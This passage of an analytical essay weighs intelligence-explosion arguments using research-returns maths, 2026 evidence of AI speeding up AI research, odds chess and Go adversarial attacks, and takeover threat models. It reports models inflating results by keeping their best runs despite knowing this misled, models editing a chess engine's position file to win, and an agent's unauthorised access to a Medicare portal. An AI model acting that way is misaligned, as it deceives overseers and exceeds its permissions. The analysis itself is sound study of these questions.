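This is less than 1, and progress accelerates, only if r is greater than 1, meaning that each doubling of research input yields more than one doubling of software efficiency. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year and that r never changes.

| r | Time for the second doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 1,023 years |
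| 0.8 | 14 months | 25 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.4 | 10 months | 4.8 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 3.3 years |

Small differences in r matter a great deal, and the estimates fall on both sides of 1. In 2024 Ege Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI put r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for image-recognition software. Their margins of error were wide, partly because nobody kept good records of how much research went into older algorithms. On this evidence, r could plausibly be somewhat above or somewhat below 1.

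### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that believers in an intelligence explosion have not justified the growth rate they assume. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may reach human-level intelligence, but doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it exceeded ours by several orders of magnitude. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad says that such a claim needs extraordinary evidence. Many things grow explosively for a while and then slow down. A famous model from 1960 fitted past world population growth and predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026.

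The more growth the advocates' conclusion requires, the more evidence they need. Infinite intelligence is not a realistic possibility, but ten doublings of software efficiency might be enough to change the world. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. His case is much stronger against growth that continues through dozens of rounds.

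Those diminishing returns are his second objection. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. Drug companies got more than forty approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. Chip makers kept to Moore's law, a doubling of transistors per chip about every two years, from 1971 to 2014 only by increasing their research effort as its productivity fell eighteenfold. AI researchers would face the same diminishing returns as human ones, because the easy discoveries would already have been made.

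The chip figures can also support the other side. At one doubling every two years, chips improved by more than 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014. An eighteenfold increase in research effort is about four doublings, so each doubling of effort produced roughly five doublings of performance, which corresponds to an r of about 5. Although chip research became much less productive, it would still have met the condition for acceleration if better chips had been able to do the research. But chips couldn't do the research, and drug research plainly has much worse returns, so the example does not establish that software would behave the same way. It does mean that an explosion is possible even if good ideas get harder to find, as long as they don't get harder to find too quickly.

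Thorstad's objections about intelligence itself are harder to answer. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather and oil reserves, where computing power grew exponentially while performance rose at best linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. An advocate can reply that whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. In the rating system for chess, every extra 400 points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to an opponent's by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in that ratio. But the advocate still has to say how many doublings of efficiency turn a competent researcher into a brilliant one, since running twice as many copies of a mediocre researcher may not produce any new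 ideas.

Thorstad is most persuasive on the older philosophical arguments. David Chalmers defended the thesis that more intelligent designers always design proportionately more intelligent systems. He compared Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. Thorstad points out that this is one example, from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. The comparison also conflates general intelligence with skill at designing computers, since many people as intelligent as Turing could not have done what he did. Bostrom suggested that an AI might improve quickly by reading the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad replies that humanity already has that library, and it has brought us only limited progress.

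Estimates of r are better evidence than one anecdote about Turing, but Thorstad's complaint applies to them too, because they describe past software progress. Even if r is 1.4 today, it might fall below 1 after three more doublings, and nobody can measure that in advance.

His remaining objections concern physical constraints, such as the billions of dollars that a new chip plant costs, and bottlenecks of the kind Amdahl's law describes. Improving software on existing chips avoids the physical constraints, since it requires no new plants. Bottlenecks remain, though, because researchers also need chips for their experiments.

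### The chip bottleneck

An AI company could soon have a million tireless researchers and no more chips than before. If every idea needs a test, most of the researchers would be standing in a queue. How much they could achieve depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, and economists have a standard formula for problems of this kind:

Y = (aL^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here Y is research output, L is research labour, K is computing power for experiments, and a is the weight on labour. ρ (rho) measures how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable, and as ρ becomes more negative they come closer to being needed in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

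Set L = K = 1 and a = 0.5, so that output starts at 1. Now let labour grow without limit while computing power stays fixed. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero, and output approaches

Y = 0.5^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ).

At ρ = −1 this is 2, and at ρ = −0.25 it is 16. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes √(LK), which has no ceiling.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
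| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.25 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |

If ρ is −1, a company that replaced its staff with a million geniuses would do two years' research in one year. If ρ is −0.25, it could approach sixteen years' worth. That is still a ceiling, but most people would consider so much progress in a year significant.

The bottleneck also makes the condition for acceleration stricter. Suppose ρ = 0 and software efficiency doubles. The company has twice as many AI researchers but the same computing power for experiments, so its research speeds up by a factor of only √2. Progress then accelerates only if r is above 2 instead of 1. If ρ is negative, growth on fixed chips must eventually slow down whatever r is, because research output approaches its ceiling while ideas keep getting harder to find. Better software may also reduce the computing power each experiment needs,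 however, and both results could then be avoided because the same chips would amount to a growing K.

Published estimates of ρ vary widely. For the economy as a whole, studies of how readily machines and workers replace each other suggest values from about −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, these give ceilings between 1.8 and about 100. Tom Davidson of Forethought has argued that AI research probably lies near the upper end of that range or above it, because clever researchers can redesign their experiments, while assembly-line workers can't redesign their machinery.

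Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily research labour and computing power can replace each other, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. If the two are good substitutes, companies should switch heavily to whichever gets cheaper, so they looked at how each company's mix changed as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. When they counted raw computing power, they found that the two replace each other easily (ρ of about 0.6, which implies that a fixed supply of computing would put no ceiling on how far extra labour could speed up research). They then counted how many experiments on the scale of the largest current models a company could afford. Each such experiment had become far more expensive as the models grew, and on this measure labour could hardly replace computing at all.

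The same data therefore support either a software explosion or almost no acceleration, depending on how large an experiment must be to be useful. Researchers routinely use a series of small training runs to predict how a large one will turn out. But some methods help small models and do nothing for large ones, which only a large run will reveal. A superintelligence would probably be better at judging which small experiments to trust, so it would need fewer large runs than people do. Nobody knows how many fewer, and ten years of data from four companies are not enough to work it out.

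### Longer tasks and more code

By late 2026 AI companies had used AI heavily enough in their own research to provide some direct evidence. But this evidence comes from very different measurements, and people often cite a gain in one as if it were a gain in all of them.

The best-known measurement is the length of task that AI completes half the time, which Williams cited as evidence of exponential progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, calls this a model's time horizon. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

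A model with a horizon of 27 hours fails at half of the tasks that take a person that long, or three to four working days. A project made of three such tasks in a row would succeed only one time in eight if nobody corrected the errors. These tasks also have clear answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tried tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good tests is an everyday part of AI research, so this is a serious gap, though a single generation of models could close it.

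The amount of code is easier to measure than its value. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, but that AI can't yet design its own successor unaided. If the engineers used to spend half their time on other work, and each piece of code still needed as much of that work as before, even instant coding could only have doubled their output. So either AI sped up the other work too, or engineers now write a lot of code that they wouldn't have bothered with when coding took more effort. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has analysed how much faster research might be going, and notes that colleagues disagree with his assumptions. One person in the discussion of his analysis described testing product ideas more quickly and cheaply but finding good ones about as often as before.

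### Is progress at Anthropic twice as fast?

In the autumn of 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying the pace of its research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

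The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. The difference may arise because earlier Anthropic models were better than their scores suggested, which would exaggerate the recent gains, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

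METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

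Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, explains what a doubling of progress would imply for algorithms. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and the algorithms that use that power. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, and the total doubles to four while computing still contributes one, algorithms must now contribute three. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithmic progress has become two to three times faster. She then assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter equally and that ρ = 0, which means labour must have grown by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. She raises this to perhaps ten because ideas are also running out faster than before. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

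The match between ten and twelve is weaker evidence than it looks. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved greatly since, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. Cotra's ten also depends on the value she assumes for ρ, which determines how much the supply of chips limits progress, and that is the point in dispute.

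We can use her estimate to test the bottleneck. If algorithms are improving three times as fast, and computing for experiments has grown no faster than before, then ρ = −1 must be wrong, because it allows output to double at most. At ρ = −0.25, a threefold speed-up is possible with about fourteen times the labour. But if the true acceleration is only 1.4 times, as the data from all developers suggest, algorithms need to be improving 1.8 times as fast, which is possible even at ρ = −1. The 2026 figures are therefore evidence against the tightest version of the bottleneck, but they don't rule it out.

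Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace due to AI as a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, and Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR was more cautious about earlier models. It agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

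In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the finding surprised people who follow the subject closely, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could explain the data as a single jump, but that the internal models make this much harder. A single jump would leave the pace where it was, whereas an acceleration that feeds on itself could, on Cotra's simplest extrapolation, lead to superintelligence within a year. However, one year of data on one company is weak evidence for extrapolating a curve whose shape depends on r and ρ.

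All these indices also favour work that a computer can mark. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures of AI ability, mostly in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models automatically on right and wrong answers. It warns that progress in other skills may not have sped up as much.

### Inventing a new method

Finding a new training method is closer to what an intelligence explosion requires than finishing a coding task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether AI models can find one. The researchers chose a technique from a recent paper, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.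 Each had to devise its own method, program it, run the experiments and beat a strong existing method.

Neither method came close to matching SDPO's gain, and Fable's did nothing useful. Sol's achieved 35 per cent of the gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Over similar running times, it achieved 15 per cent, apparently by copying older techniques.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores, although their own reasoning shows that they knew this was misleading. If chance typically moves a score by one point, the best of ten identical runs will score about 1.5 points above the method's true average. In a company, someone would have to check every result for this, which would use up some of the time the AI saved.

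Newer models that already knew about SDPO did better but still didn't match the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of SDPO. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO, gave up after several bad results and reported a different change that contributed little. Both models knew the idea but failed to carry it out, so execution was a problem as well as a shortage of ideas.

The test is hard, since SDPO is a success picked from the many things people tried. Most human teams with 3,000 hours of chip time would probably fail to match it too. AI can also speed up a company's research without inventing whole methods alone, because researchers can come up with the ideas and hand over the programming, debugging and overnight runs. The results are therefore compatible with METR's doubling at Anthropic, but they count against the view that AI could already keep the process going without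 people.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described a third situation. As the news site Decrypt reported, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, yet the company saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

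Seven weeks later the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports an interview in which he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. By this he meant AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. He may have been describing newer work, or promoting it. But both statements could also be true of the same laboratory. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company needs more and more research labour just to keep progress steady, and AI could be supplying most of the extra labour without the index rising any faster.

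## How much does greater skill gain against an opponent who responds?

Unlike an AI researcher training a model, someone in a game or a fight has an opponent trying to make them fail. Sceptics argue that opponents would limit a superintelligence by responding to whatever it did. Game theory gives exact conditions under which a weaker player is safe, and experiments with chess and Go programs show how much a stronger player can gain when those conditions don't hold.

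### A game that no intelligence can win

In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then reveal both coins. If the coins match, one player, Even, wins a penny from the other, Odd; otherwise Odd wins a penny from Even.

Suppose Odd tosses the coin instead of choosing. Whatever Even shows, the coins match half the time, so Even's average gain is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0. A superintelligence playing as Even would still average zero, even if it had read everything Odd ever wrote, because the toss doesn't depend on anything it knows.

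People who choose for themselves are less safe. If Odd shows heads with probability q, Even can win an average of 2q − 1 pennies a round by always showing heads, or 1 − 2q by always showing tails. If Odd shows heads 60 per cent of the time, Even wins an average of 0.2 pennies a round by always showing heads. Most people's habits are subtler than that, but simple machines can detect them. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon built machines at Bell Labs that looked for patterns in a person's recent choices and won more than half of the rounds.

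John von Neumann proved the general result, the minimax theorem, in 1928. Suppose each of two players has a finite list of options, and whatever one wins the other loses. Let u(x, y) be the first player's average gain when the two choose at random with probabilities x and y. Then

max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)] = v.

The left side is the most the first player can guarantee after announcing the probabilities x to an opponent who then picks the best reply. On the right, the second player announces y first. Both sides equal v, the value of the game, which is the average result each player can guarantee. Neither player therefore loses anything by revealing the probabilities, as long as the actual choice stays secret. In matching pennies, v is 0.

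The exploitability of a strategy y is how much more than the value a best-responding opponent can win from it:

exploitability of y = [max over x of u(x, y)] − v.

This amount is zero for a player who tosses the coin and 0.2 pennies a round for one who shows heads 60 per cent of the time. An opponent's average winnings cannot exceed the game's value plus this amount, however intelligent the opponent is.

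In 2015 researchers at the University of Alberta published a program that comes close to this kind of safety in a much more complicated game, a two-player form of poker called heads-up limit Texas hold'em. Its exploitability, the most an opponent can expect to win from it, is about a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. Even a superintelligence could expect to win at most one big blind from it over a thousand hands.

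Tossing a coin is safe, but it also wins nothing on average against an opponent who always shows heads. To profit from that opponent, Even has to always show heads too, and would then lose every round to anyone who noticed and played tails.

### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem assumes that the rules are fixed and that both players know them. If Even has hidden a camera that sees Odd's coin, Even can match it every time. Odd can keep tossing the coin perfectly and still lose a penny every round, because they are now playing a different game, whose value is 1. Here the more skilled player gains by finding an option that the other didn't know about.

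It also assumes two players with opposed interests. Suppose three people each show a coin, and anyone whose coin differs from the other two pays each of them a penny. If all three toss their coins, everyone breaks even on average. But if two of them secretly agree to both show the same random sequence of heads and tails, the third is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of one penny a round. The third player can't prevent this by choosing heads or tails differently, and needs a partner. A more intelligent player might therefore gain just by being more persuasive.

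When the players have some interests in common, a guaranteed minimum may be worth very little. A woman who would sell her house for as little as £200,000 can always refuse to sell, so she is sure of doing no worse than keeping it. But if the buyer would pay up to £260,000, the better negotiator could take most of the £60,000 difference.

Finally, the weaker player has to be able to find and carry out the safe strategy. In matching pennies, the player can do this by flipping a coin to choose heads or tails. Chess also has a safe strategy, because from any position either one side can force a win or both can force at least a draw. But nobody knows that strategy, so players rely on judgement, and a stronger player can exploit their mistakes.

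### Chess without a queen

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses a missing queen as its example of a handicap that not even superintelligence could overcome. It rates DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero at about 3500 and estimates that playing without a queen would reduce this to about 1500. A grandmaster rated 2500 should then beat it easily, scoring more than 99 per cent by the standard rating formula.

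The open-source project Leela Chess Zero has since made versions of its program that start without a piece against an opponent with a full set. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that these had played more than a million games on the website Lichess by December 2025. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs them on his home computers and reports many of the results.

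In a forum thread, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), Kaufman counted 446 games in which Leela played without its queen against people with Lichess ratings above 3000 for one-minute chess. Leela won 338 and lost 58. But in the same thread Kaufman noted that Joel Benjamin, a three-time United States champion, had scored 94 per cent against the queenless Leela with ten minutes for each game and three extra seconds per move. The prediction about AlphaZero was roughly right for slower games and badly wrong for very fast ones. (One-minute games also reward quick hands. Uri Blass pointed out in the thread that nobody needs to move a mouse fast in a long game.)

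With a smaller handicap, Leela beats the best players in the world at fast chess. When Leela started without a knight, Hikaru Nakamura lost 13 of 16 games, a far better result than others in the world's top 50 had managed (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). Nakamura then played Leela without a rook, but the larger handicap helped him less than he expected, and he lost 9.5 to 4.5 (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). In somewhat longer games, Leela without a knight beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman by 15 points to 3, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024).

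In the table, "3 + 2" means the human has three minutes for the game plus two seconds for each move. Leela usually moves within a second or two.

| Leela's missing piece | Opponent | Human's time | Leela's wins, draws, losses | Leela's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | Players above 3000 at one-minute chess | 1 + 0 | 338, 50, 58 | 81% |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 + 2 | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |
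| Rook | Jerusalem players, average rating 2166 | 90 + 30 | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 + 2 | 13, 2, 1 | 88% |
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 + 10 | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin | 10 + 3 | 62, 14, 1 | 90% |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin | 60 + 30 | 1, 5, 2 | 44% |

Benjamin's two results are the best evidence on thinking time, because the human and the missing piece are the same in both. When he had about seven times as long to think, his score rose from 10 per cent to 56, a gain of roughly 400 rating points. The slower match had only eight games, so the true gain could be much larger or smaller. The rook games suggest a similar effect. Leela Chess Zero estimates that Leela without a rook plays at a level of 2909 in fast games and 2321 in the long games in Jerusalem, though Leela's opponents there were much weaker.

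The Jerusalem players had more time, at 90 minutes each, as well as an extra rook and prize money to play for, but they won only five of 31 games. The players who won all had an accuracy of at least 97 per cent, as measured by Stockfish, and some lost with more than 90 per cent. Leela kept the position complicated until its opponents overlooked something.

In March 2026 the team tried a larger handicap in fast games, in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 games. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast players, won 20 to 14 after a losing record on his first day. People needed more than 70 moves on average to beat Leela, so even one extra second per move helped them a great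 deal.

### Where Leela's points come from

A chess game in which one side starts without a knight, a rook or a queen is almost certainly a forced win for the other side, though nobody has proved it. If a win counts as one point and a draw as half, the value of the game for Leela, which starts without the piece, is therefore 0, and it scores only when its human opponent makes a mistake. Its average score is a minimum estimate of that opponent's exploitability. Benjamin's exploitability was at least 0.9 points per game with ten minutes and at least 0.44 with an hour.

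The true figures could be higher, because Leela is not the best possible exploiter. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* points out that Leela learned from a model of human play in general, but could instead study a particular opponent's past games to predict that person's mistakes.

Exploiting people takes a different skill from ordinary chess strength. In March 2024, a version of Leela that used a strong regular network lost a knight-odds match to grandmaster David Navara 7–3. By December, the team had trained a network for odds games, and it beat Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating as Navara, 9.5–4.5. These scores come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025).

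More computing can even make Leela play worse. A chess program normally chooses its moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best reply. Kaufman (2025) explains in the thread on Benjamin's match that when Leela searches more deeply from a lost position, it just evaluates every move as losing. It then picks the move that would hold out longest against a perfect opponent instead of one that a person might answer wrongly. In tests against programs that imitate human grandmasters, Leela playing without a knight did best when it examined about 15,000 positions per move. The team allows it only 800 positions per move when it plays without a queen.

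In this case, adding computing power makes results worse, but a better design could prevent that, and a superintelligence might find one. Blass argued that a correct search would estimate how likely each human reply is. Kaufman agreed, adding that nobody had yet found a better method for odds games.

A weaker player can also become harder to exploit without getting any better at chess. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal describes beating Stockfish at queen odds by playing cautiously and trading pieces whenever possible. Counting a queen as nine points, titotal started with 39 points of material against 30, or 30 per cent more. After both sides had traded their bishops and knights, titotal had 27 against 18, or 50 per cent more. Having fewer pieces on the board also left fewer traps to fall into. However, Stockfish was not specially trained to play at odds, and Leela's odds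 versions avoid such trades whenever they can.

If enough pieces are traded, skill stops mattering. A player with a king and queen against a lone king can force checkmate within ten moves, and beginners can learn how in an afternoon. Even a superintelligence playing the lone king couldn't prevent it. An extra queen is a much less reliable advantage at the start of the game, when 31 pieces are on the board and a master has to find dozens of good moves in a row.

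The totals from casual online games probably overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning stop playing or choose a smaller advantage, while people who keep losing play another game. Some also move as fast as Leela and waste their extra time. Organised matches largely avoid the first problem, and Leela still does remarkably well in them. Based on the Jerusalem results, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in long games Leela would be an even match for a player rated about 2400 when it starts without a rook, or 2600 when it starts without a knight. The world's best players are rated around 2800, so they should still beat it.

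By the same estimates, a knight is worth about three pawns at the start of a game, a rook four and a queen eight. Skill far beyond any human's can therefore make up for being about three pawns behind against a strong grandmaster who has plenty of time, and more than four against one who has only a few minutes.

### How a weak Go player beat a superhuman program

A player can be superhuman on average and still be easy to exploit. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a leading free Go program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned which moves led to wins.

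The attacker discovered that KataGo misjudges groups of stones that form a ring. It lets KataGo build a large ring and then surrounds it, and KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save. The attacker plays ordinary Go so badly that amateurs can beat it, but its attack worked even when KataGo examined up to ten million possibilities per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

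KataGo's rating didn't reveal this weakness, because a rating measures how well a player does against its usual opponents. Exploitability measures how badly a player would do against the opponent best able to beat it. Unlike Leela's human opponents in chess, who lose to a far stronger player, KataGo lost to a far weaker one.

KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by adding positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that an earlier attacker, retrained against the December 2023 version of KataGo, won 65 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 possibilities per move. The developer added positions from the new attacks in February 2024, but another retrained attacker still won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version, which examined 65,536 possibilities per move. This time the ring was larger and more oblong, but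 a person could easily have played the position correctly.

The attackers won less often than they had against the original program, so the repairs probably removed some of its weaknesses. These tests end in May 2024, so they don't show how vulnerable KataGo is in 2026. Even if the current version stops every known attack, it could still be vulnerable to new ones, since researchers got past earlier repairs by training a new attacker.

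For a sceptic, this is encouraging evidence that people could beat something much better than they are, although people had played KataGo for years without finding the weakness. A computer search found it, with unlimited practice against a copy of KataGo. Anyone with a copy of an AI system, including the company that made it, could search it for weaknesses in the same way. An AI could also search the software that people rely on for defence. It can't play millions of games against a copy of a particular person, but it could practise against an imitation, as Leela did.

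### Better decisions or faster ones?

Leela gains an advantage from speed as well as skill because, unlike a human, it can play well in a second. Speed also complicated DeepMind's attempt to measure the skill of AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II. Players build bases and command armies in real time, so someone who clicks fast enough can win with a worse plan.

In January 2019 an early version of AlphaStar beat two professional players. It averaged fewer actions per minute than they did, but critics pointed out that it could act with superhuman speed and precision at decisive moments in a battle. Some of its wins may have been due more to this speed and precision than to strategy.

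For the next version, DeepMind (2019) worked with the professional player Dario Wünsch to set stricter limits on how often AlphaStar could act. The program also had to use a camera that showed only part of the map at a time, as people do. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* explains that the game's designers had human reaction times in mind, so removing limits on speed changes the nature of the game. AlphaStar's peak rates of action were now substantially below those of human players, and its computing time added a delay. It still reached Grandmaster, the top league, and ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players.

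This is good evidence that AlphaStar made better decisions than most players, since it no longer acted faster, but weaker evidence about the very best players. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* argues that counting actions per minute isn't enough to determine how much speed mattered. A fair comparison would also account for the accuracy of each click, the difference between actions in and out of combat, and the work of moving the camera. Professionals' totals are inflated by many clicks that do nothing, while almost all of a program's actions can be useful.

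The limits help show what intelligence contributes by itself. Outside a game, nobody could be sure of imposing them, and a hostile AI would benefit from both its speed and its judgement.

### When the list of moves is open

Advocates have a good objection to all these comparisons. Leela can't add a queen to the board, bribe its opponent or cut the power to his computer, but a superintelligence could look for ways to do such things. Language models have already done so in a small way. In a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, some models told to win against a strong chess engine edited the file that stored the position.

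The mathematics also changes when there is no fixed list of options. Suppose two players each write down a whole number, and the larger number wins a penny. Neither has a safe strategy, because even if one picks at random, the other can name a number large enough to win almost every time. The minimax theorem doesn't apply because there are infinitely many options, and this game has no value. Whoever can name larger numbers wins nearly every time. A contest to invent better weapons might resemble this game more than matching pennies.

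So people can't count on a safe strategy against a superintelligence, and nobody can convert a lead in intelligence into an equivalent number of knights or rooks. But when no rules limit the moves, the weaker side has more options too. People can disconnect a machine, change a password or call for help, none of which a chess player may do. They can also simplify a situation, for example by giving an AI fewer permissions, as titotal simplified games by trading pieces. Extra thinking time also helps outside chess, because people who have an hour to check a decision will notice mistakes that they would miss in a minute. But the extra time helps only if they know that they are in a contest and the AI can't act before the hour is up.

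Leela's developers could improve it through a huge number of games, and losing a game did them no harm. *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, an essay quoted in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, argues that an AI plotting against its developers would lack this advantage. People who test the safeguards can try an attack, fail and try again, but an AI that fails and gets caught is probably in a much worse position. It might rehearse in a simulation instead, but an AI planning against a company or a government would have to guess how the people there would react, whereas a chess program can practise on exactly the board it will later play on.

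## Would a lead in intelligence let one AI outpace everyone else's response?

Even if an AI that turned against its developers could guess how they would react, it would still need chips to run on, money or helpers, and enough time before anybody interfered. Sceptics think these needs would keep even a superintelligence from dominating everyone else. Many advocates of the case for AI catastrophe reply that people would meet most of these needs voluntarily.

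### How to build a robot army

The sceptical argument has four steps:

1. To change the world against other people's wishes, an AI needs resources and access, such as chips, money, factories and permissions.
2. Getting these takes time and leaves traces.
3. People, governments and other AIs can notice the traces and respond with resources of their own.
4. So an AI that plans better than anyone else still can't stop others from acting, and what they do may be enough to defeat it.

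In replies to readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee considered an AI that has a trillion dollars, can do the mental work of a million people, and is trying to build an army. In most rich countries, it would need a permit for a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would realise what they were building, and some would tell the government. On a deserted island, the AI would first have to build ports and airports, and someone would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops around the world could make small arms, but not the heavy equipment that a global war requires.

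Lee grants that a superintelligence might think of something he can't. His readers suggested that it could earn money from remote jobs and hire people in distant cities, or hijack the software that tells warehouse staff what to pack. Lee found such examples interesting but couldn't see how they would lead to taking over the world. He did think it "totally plausible" that an AI could do great harm if people had already put it in charge of everything, and he recommends keeping AI away from weapons and key infrastructure. His argument is therefore strongest against scenarios in which an AI starts with nothing and has to hide.

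The argument's last step is the weakest, because an AI doesn't have to stop others from acting. Leela's opponents get to answer every move, and most still lose. A hostile AI would only need to ensure that people respond too late or too weakly, so the argument depends on how soon people notice and what they can still do by then.

People can't respond to an AI's actions until they learn of them, which can take a long time. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the government 84 days later, in an email to Medicare's public inbox. The government has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's health records, and the breach was nothing like an attempted takeover.

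### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more general version of the sceptical argument. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, they write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems", so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a bank can refuse to let an AI move money, however clever the AI becomes. Kalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, describes their diagram comparing two views of how people might lose control. In one view, greater capability leads more or less inevitably to greater power, so safety depends on controlling what capable systems do with that power. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can intervene earlier, using institutions, incentives and regulation to keep a capable system from becoming powerful.

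The words "and should be" make this partly a recommendation. If the bank lets its AI move money because this saves a few minutes per payment, the external limit disappears even though the AI did nothing to remove it.

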